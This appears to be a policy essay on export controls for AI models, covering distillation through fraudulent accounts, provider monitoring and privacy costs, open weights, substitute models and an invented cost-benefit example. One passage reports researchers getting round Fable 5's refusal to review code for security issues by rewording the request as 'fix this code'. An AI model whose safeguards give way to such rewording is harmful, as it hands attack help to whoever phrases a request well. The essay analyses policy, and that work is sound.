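An ownership rule depends on knowing who the customer is. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

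Much of the access came through commercial proxy services, which buy or create large numbers of accounts and resell their use. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, the network could replace it with another. Checking the shareholders of the registered account holder would have accomplished little, because the account holder was not the company using the model.

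The evidence is stronger against some companies than others. Thirteen million exchanges are hard to explain as ordinary office use. But 300 programmers who each sent Claude 50 messages a day would reach DeepSeek's total in ten working days, so that number alone is not evidence of copying. Anthropic also relied on the content of the prompts, some of which asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Such reasoning is useful for training another model. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Outsiders cannot repeat that analysis without Anthropic's records.

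Even if Anthropic misidentified one of the companies, thousands of accounts had evaded its ban on Chinese-owned businesses, which honest businesses could obey by disclosing their ownership. Anthropic could require every customer to prove its ownership, but millions of people use Claude through personal accounts, which have no shareholders to check, and a proxy service can pay some of them for their logins. Looking for coordinated accounts that send similar prompts is more promising, because a reseller can disguise its customers' names more easily than it can disguise millions of requests with the same purpose.

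## Where AI models differ from intrusion software

Anthropic can look for coordinated accounts because it runs Claude on its own servers. A company that shipped a penetration-testing tool abroad in 2013 could not observe its customers this way. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes this as a shift from controlling things to controlling relationships. Western controls during the Cold War restricted machines and blueprints, while the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restricted access to a running service.

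Katie Moussouris, who helped renegotiate the intrusion software controls, wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the June order, like the 2013 text, risked "harming defense while doing nothing to impede attackers." The comparison is strong on the harm to defense, since both rules unintentionally restricted defenders. It is weaker on impeding attackers, because the provider of a hosted model can act against them in ways that a software exporter cannot.

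### Watching users and cutting them off

An official who licenses a software export decides once, usually before the buyer has done anything, whereas an AI provider decides again with every request. In a single day, the provider can help a customer with a contract, refuse to write an exploit for the same customer, and then close the account.

Being able to act after delivery helps an AI provider most with end-use control, because the provider can respond when a customer's purpose changes. A spyware buyer's signed promise cannot prevent such a change. It also helps with end-user control, since a provider that approves the wrong customer can withdraw the approval. A spyware company can withhold updates, but that works more slowly.

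The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* bases a policy proposal on this difference. It compares AI to malware rather than uranium, and recommends that governments focus less on denying chips and more on the cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools through which people use models. This approach would resemble fraud prevention more than efforts to stop the spread of weapons.

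AI providers do not catch all misuse. Anthropic noticed the 2025 espionage campaign only after some of the break-ins had happened. Even when a provider closes an account, the user keeps any exploit code they have already saved.

Outsiders are also less likely to notice misuse that the provider misses. Just Security points out that someone who prompts a public model leaves little evidence that investigators could find independently. Researchers found Pegasus on victims' phones without NSO Group's help, but a victim's computer may show no sign that an AI model wrote the attack. The provider may hold the only record, so the public has to trust it to look for misuse by its paying customers and report what it finds.

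### The privacy cost

A provider that monitors for misuse also sees a lot of legitimate activity. A hospital's requests may contain patient records, and a security team's may list flaws it has not yet fixed. A log of these requests would be useful to a thief, or to a government with legal power over the provider. In contrast, a traditional testing tool could run on the customer's own machines without its maker learning anything about how it was used.

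Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI providers to the hubs of financial and internet networks. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman had shown that a state that controls such a hub can cut others off or monitor the traffic, and they called the monitoring the "panopticon effect." Woodward and Rogoyski write that countries can reduce risks such as foreign visibility into sensitive data through legal control over their data and the power to audit AI systems.

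End-use control intrudes more on privacy than end-user control. To judge use, the provider has to screen what everyone writes, because it does not know in advance who is malicious. Software can do most of the screening, but people may still have to read the conversations it flags. A check on the end user requires a passport or a share register and can be done without screening conversations. That is less intrusive for most companies, though it may be serious for a dissident or a programmer who has good reason to stay anonymous.

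In practice, providers often restrict access by both end use and end user. The campaigners behind the 2013 controls wanted to protect people from surveillance, but applying the same kind of control to a hosted model requires some surveillance of its users.

### One model with many purposes

FinFisher's spyware had essentially one function, so a government that refused a license knew what the buyer would lose. A general-purpose model can draft letters, check code and explain medical results. Barring someone from the model because they might use it for hacking also denies them these other uses, whereas a filter can block only the hacking. This difference favors restricting models by end use, at least when they are hosted.

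An article from the Council on Foreign Relations criticized an American control on software for analyzing geospatial images because the same code could process medical scans or 3-D games. It preferred rules with numerical limits, such as on the size of a chip's features. The objection is fair for exporters, who have to classify a file before anyone uses it. It has less force for a provider that hosts a model and can see whether a customer has uploaded a chest scan or a satellite picture. A developer that ships the model itself mostly loses this advantage.

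SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reaches a similar conclusion about the Wassenaar lists. If a model was trained on data collected and labeled for a weapon, an official can infer its purpose from that data and reasonably call it "specially designed." Officials cannot infer a general model's purpose this way, and controlling all widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. SIPRI suggests that governments specify which end uses should trigger a control, such as fully autonomous weapons.

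AI models also have far more users than spyware has customers. A government can spend weeks investigating a proposed sale of spyware to one police force, but checks on millions of AI users will be shallow. Careful vetting is therefore realistic only for a small group given access to unusually dangerous capabilities.

### Requests without the network

The provider of a hosted model sees a customer's requests but often cannot see the system that the answers will affect. The provider therefore often cannot tell whether the system's owner has consented, which weakens end-use control.

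Moussouris, who had read the Amazon paper that led to the June order, reports that Fable 5 refused to review code for "security issues." The researchers instead asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the results into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris regards this as ordinary defensive work and thinks nobody can remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software. A thief with a stolen copy of a bank's code could send the same request as the bank's programmer. Bratus and others made the same argument about shared techniques in 2015.

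An AI agent that carries out an attack reveals more, because its commands may include the target's address, though the address does not show who gave permission for the attack.

Recipient checks can supply some of the missing information, such as a tester's employer and past clients. A provider could also ask testers to prove that they control a target, for example by placing a code on the target's website. Companies that issue website security certificates already ask for this kind of proof. It would work for a team testing its own public website, but not for someone studying a program on a laptop.

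### Weights that nobody can recall

All of the provider's advantages depend on keeping the weights private. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights. The provider can no longer see requests, close accounts or update the safeguards.

The 2013 controls did not cover published hacking tools. But an exploit loses most of its value when people repair the flaw it uses, while a published model that can find new flaws keeps its value for longer.

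In July 2026, Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed much worse than the best closed models in tests of hacking ability. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, British and American government testers gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so with about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated company network with weak defenses, it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

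The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so these results understate Kimi K3's appeal to criminals. They have to choose between a weaker model that will attempt an attack and a stronger one that will probably refuse.

Recipient checks work no better than filters for open models. Another essay in Just Security argues that making developers of open models verify their users would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse. In July, the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and member companies, asked the US government to base safeguards on a model's capability, users and deployment, not on whether it is published. Companies that host an open model could apply such safeguards, but someone who runs a private copy could ignore them.

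Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Hardware is an obvious candidate because large models need many chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 trillion bytes when stored at four bits each. That would fill the memory of about 18 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, which is too many for a hobbyist but far below the roughly 760 H100s at which BIS's rule on rented chips starts to apply.

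Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that controls on digital goods have historically been far less effective than controls on physical ones. American limits on strong encryption are the usual example. Researchers and open-source programmers spread the knowledge anyway, and the government had dropped most of the limits by 2000. Published weights fit this pattern well, but hosted models fit it less well because the customer never gets a copy to pass on.

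### Substitutes

A user whom one provider turns away can try another. The supply of leading AI models is more concentrated than that of spyware, which has makers in 31 countries. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for developing and running leading models, and that all 50 of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. A rule that both governments agreed on would cover almost the whole supply, but the two are rivals, and companies in each country want the customers that the other turns away.

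Wassenaar cannot easily fix this. Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, notes that Wassenaar's 42 members do not include China or Israel, and that spyware companies can avoid a license requirement by moving their offices. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) applies this experience to AI. It cites the Israeli company QuaDream, which used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers, and a news report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singaporean subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. It also cites Anthropic's accusation that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

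Spyware sellers crossed borders to escape the rules, whereas in these AI cases the customers did. A leading AI developer would find it hard to move its data centers, but its customers can open an account in another country in minutes. The Atlantic Council concludes that governments should keep export controls but extend them beyond named companies to resellers, owners and key employees. That would make an American recipient list harder to evade, but it would not stop anyone from using a Chinese model instead.

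Substitutes limit both approaches, because even a perfect filter or list controls access to only one model. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the June order was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere, and Anthropic's tests on weaker models support that view. Just Security notes that US law lets BIS remove or loosen a control when foreign suppliers offer something comparable, but only after assessing the specific item. Both the American model and its foreign competitor may be out of date by the time officials finish.

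Restricting a model by end user probably strengthens its substitutes more than restricting it by end use. A filter on hacking sends people who want help with hacking to other models, while a ban on foreigners also sends away lawyers and hospitals, which can do nothing to qualify. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

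Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026. The June order cannot explain most of that rise, since it came near the end of the period and the Chinese models are much cheaper. OpenRouter does not represent the whole market, but its figures show that many customers are willing to switch.

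### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a model has 1,000,000 users, that 1,000 of them are malicious and, for simplicity, that each user either gets help with security work or does not.

If a model has a million users and 1,000 of them are malicious, a use filter that stops 99 percent of the malicious users and wrongly blocks 5 percent of the others would let 10 malicious users through and block 49,950 legitimate ones. Reviewers who read all the blocked conversations would read those of about 50 legitimate users for each malicious one.

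If a recipient list admits 20 percent of 999,000 legitimate users and 1 percent of 1,000 malicious ones, it lets ten malicious users through and shuts out 799,200 legitimate ones.

The provider can also combine the tests. If users need to pass only one, the provider blocks 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01 percent of malicious users. It also blocks the 0.05 × 0.80 = 4 percent of legitimate users whom the filter wrongly rejects and who are not on the list. If users must pass both tests, 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 percent of malicious users and 0.95 × 0.20 = 19 percent of legitimate users get access. These calculations assume that the two tests make errors independently.

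| Rule | Malicious users who get through | Legitimate users blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Use filter only | 10 | 49,950 |
| Recipient list only | 10 | 799,200 |
| Either test is enough | About 20 | 39,960 |
| Both tests required | 0.1 on average | 809,190 |

Vetted access programs roughly follow the third rule, because approved customers can skip much of the filter everyone else faces. Compared with the filter alone, that rule lets in 9,990 more legitimate users and about ten more malicious ones. It is worthwhile if admitting a malicious user does less than about 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one. Requiring users to pass both tests stops almost all of the ten malicious users who pass the filter, but it also blocks another 759,240 legitimate users, or about 77,000 for each malicious user stopped. That could make sense for a model that helps people build biological weapons,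 but hardly for one that helps them write phishing emails.

The example counts all malicious users equally, although one intelligence service may do more damage than hundreds of petty thieves. The ten who get through are also likely to be among the most capable. Among legitimate users, a hospital under attack loses more from a refusal than a student does.

Malicious users can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, about 634 of the 1,000 would succeed at least once in 100 attempts. A hosted provider can reduce that number by closing accounts after repeated refusals, if it can recognize when the same person opens a new account.

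The two tests' errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a group that can set up a convincing front company can probably disguise its requests as well. If the same ten malicious users pass both tests, all ten get through, instead of the 0.1 expected if the errors were independent.

For legitimate users, the overlap depends on whom the provider puts on the list. If the provider admits mainly large companies that rarely ask about security, the list may help almost none of the 49,950 people whom the filter wrongly blocks. If the provider seeks out the security researchers and programmers among those people, the list could help them all, since it has room for 199,800 legitimate users. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris predicts something closer to the first outcome, writing that most of the organizations that need AI's help will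 never qualify for Mythos.

The example also leaves out other models. If 900 of the 990 malicious users whom the filter stops can do the same work with another model, the filter prevents harm from only 90. Legitimate users can switch as well, so a wrongful refusal does them less harm. But switching can be harder for them than for criminals, because a bank, for example, may forbid its staff to use unapproved models.
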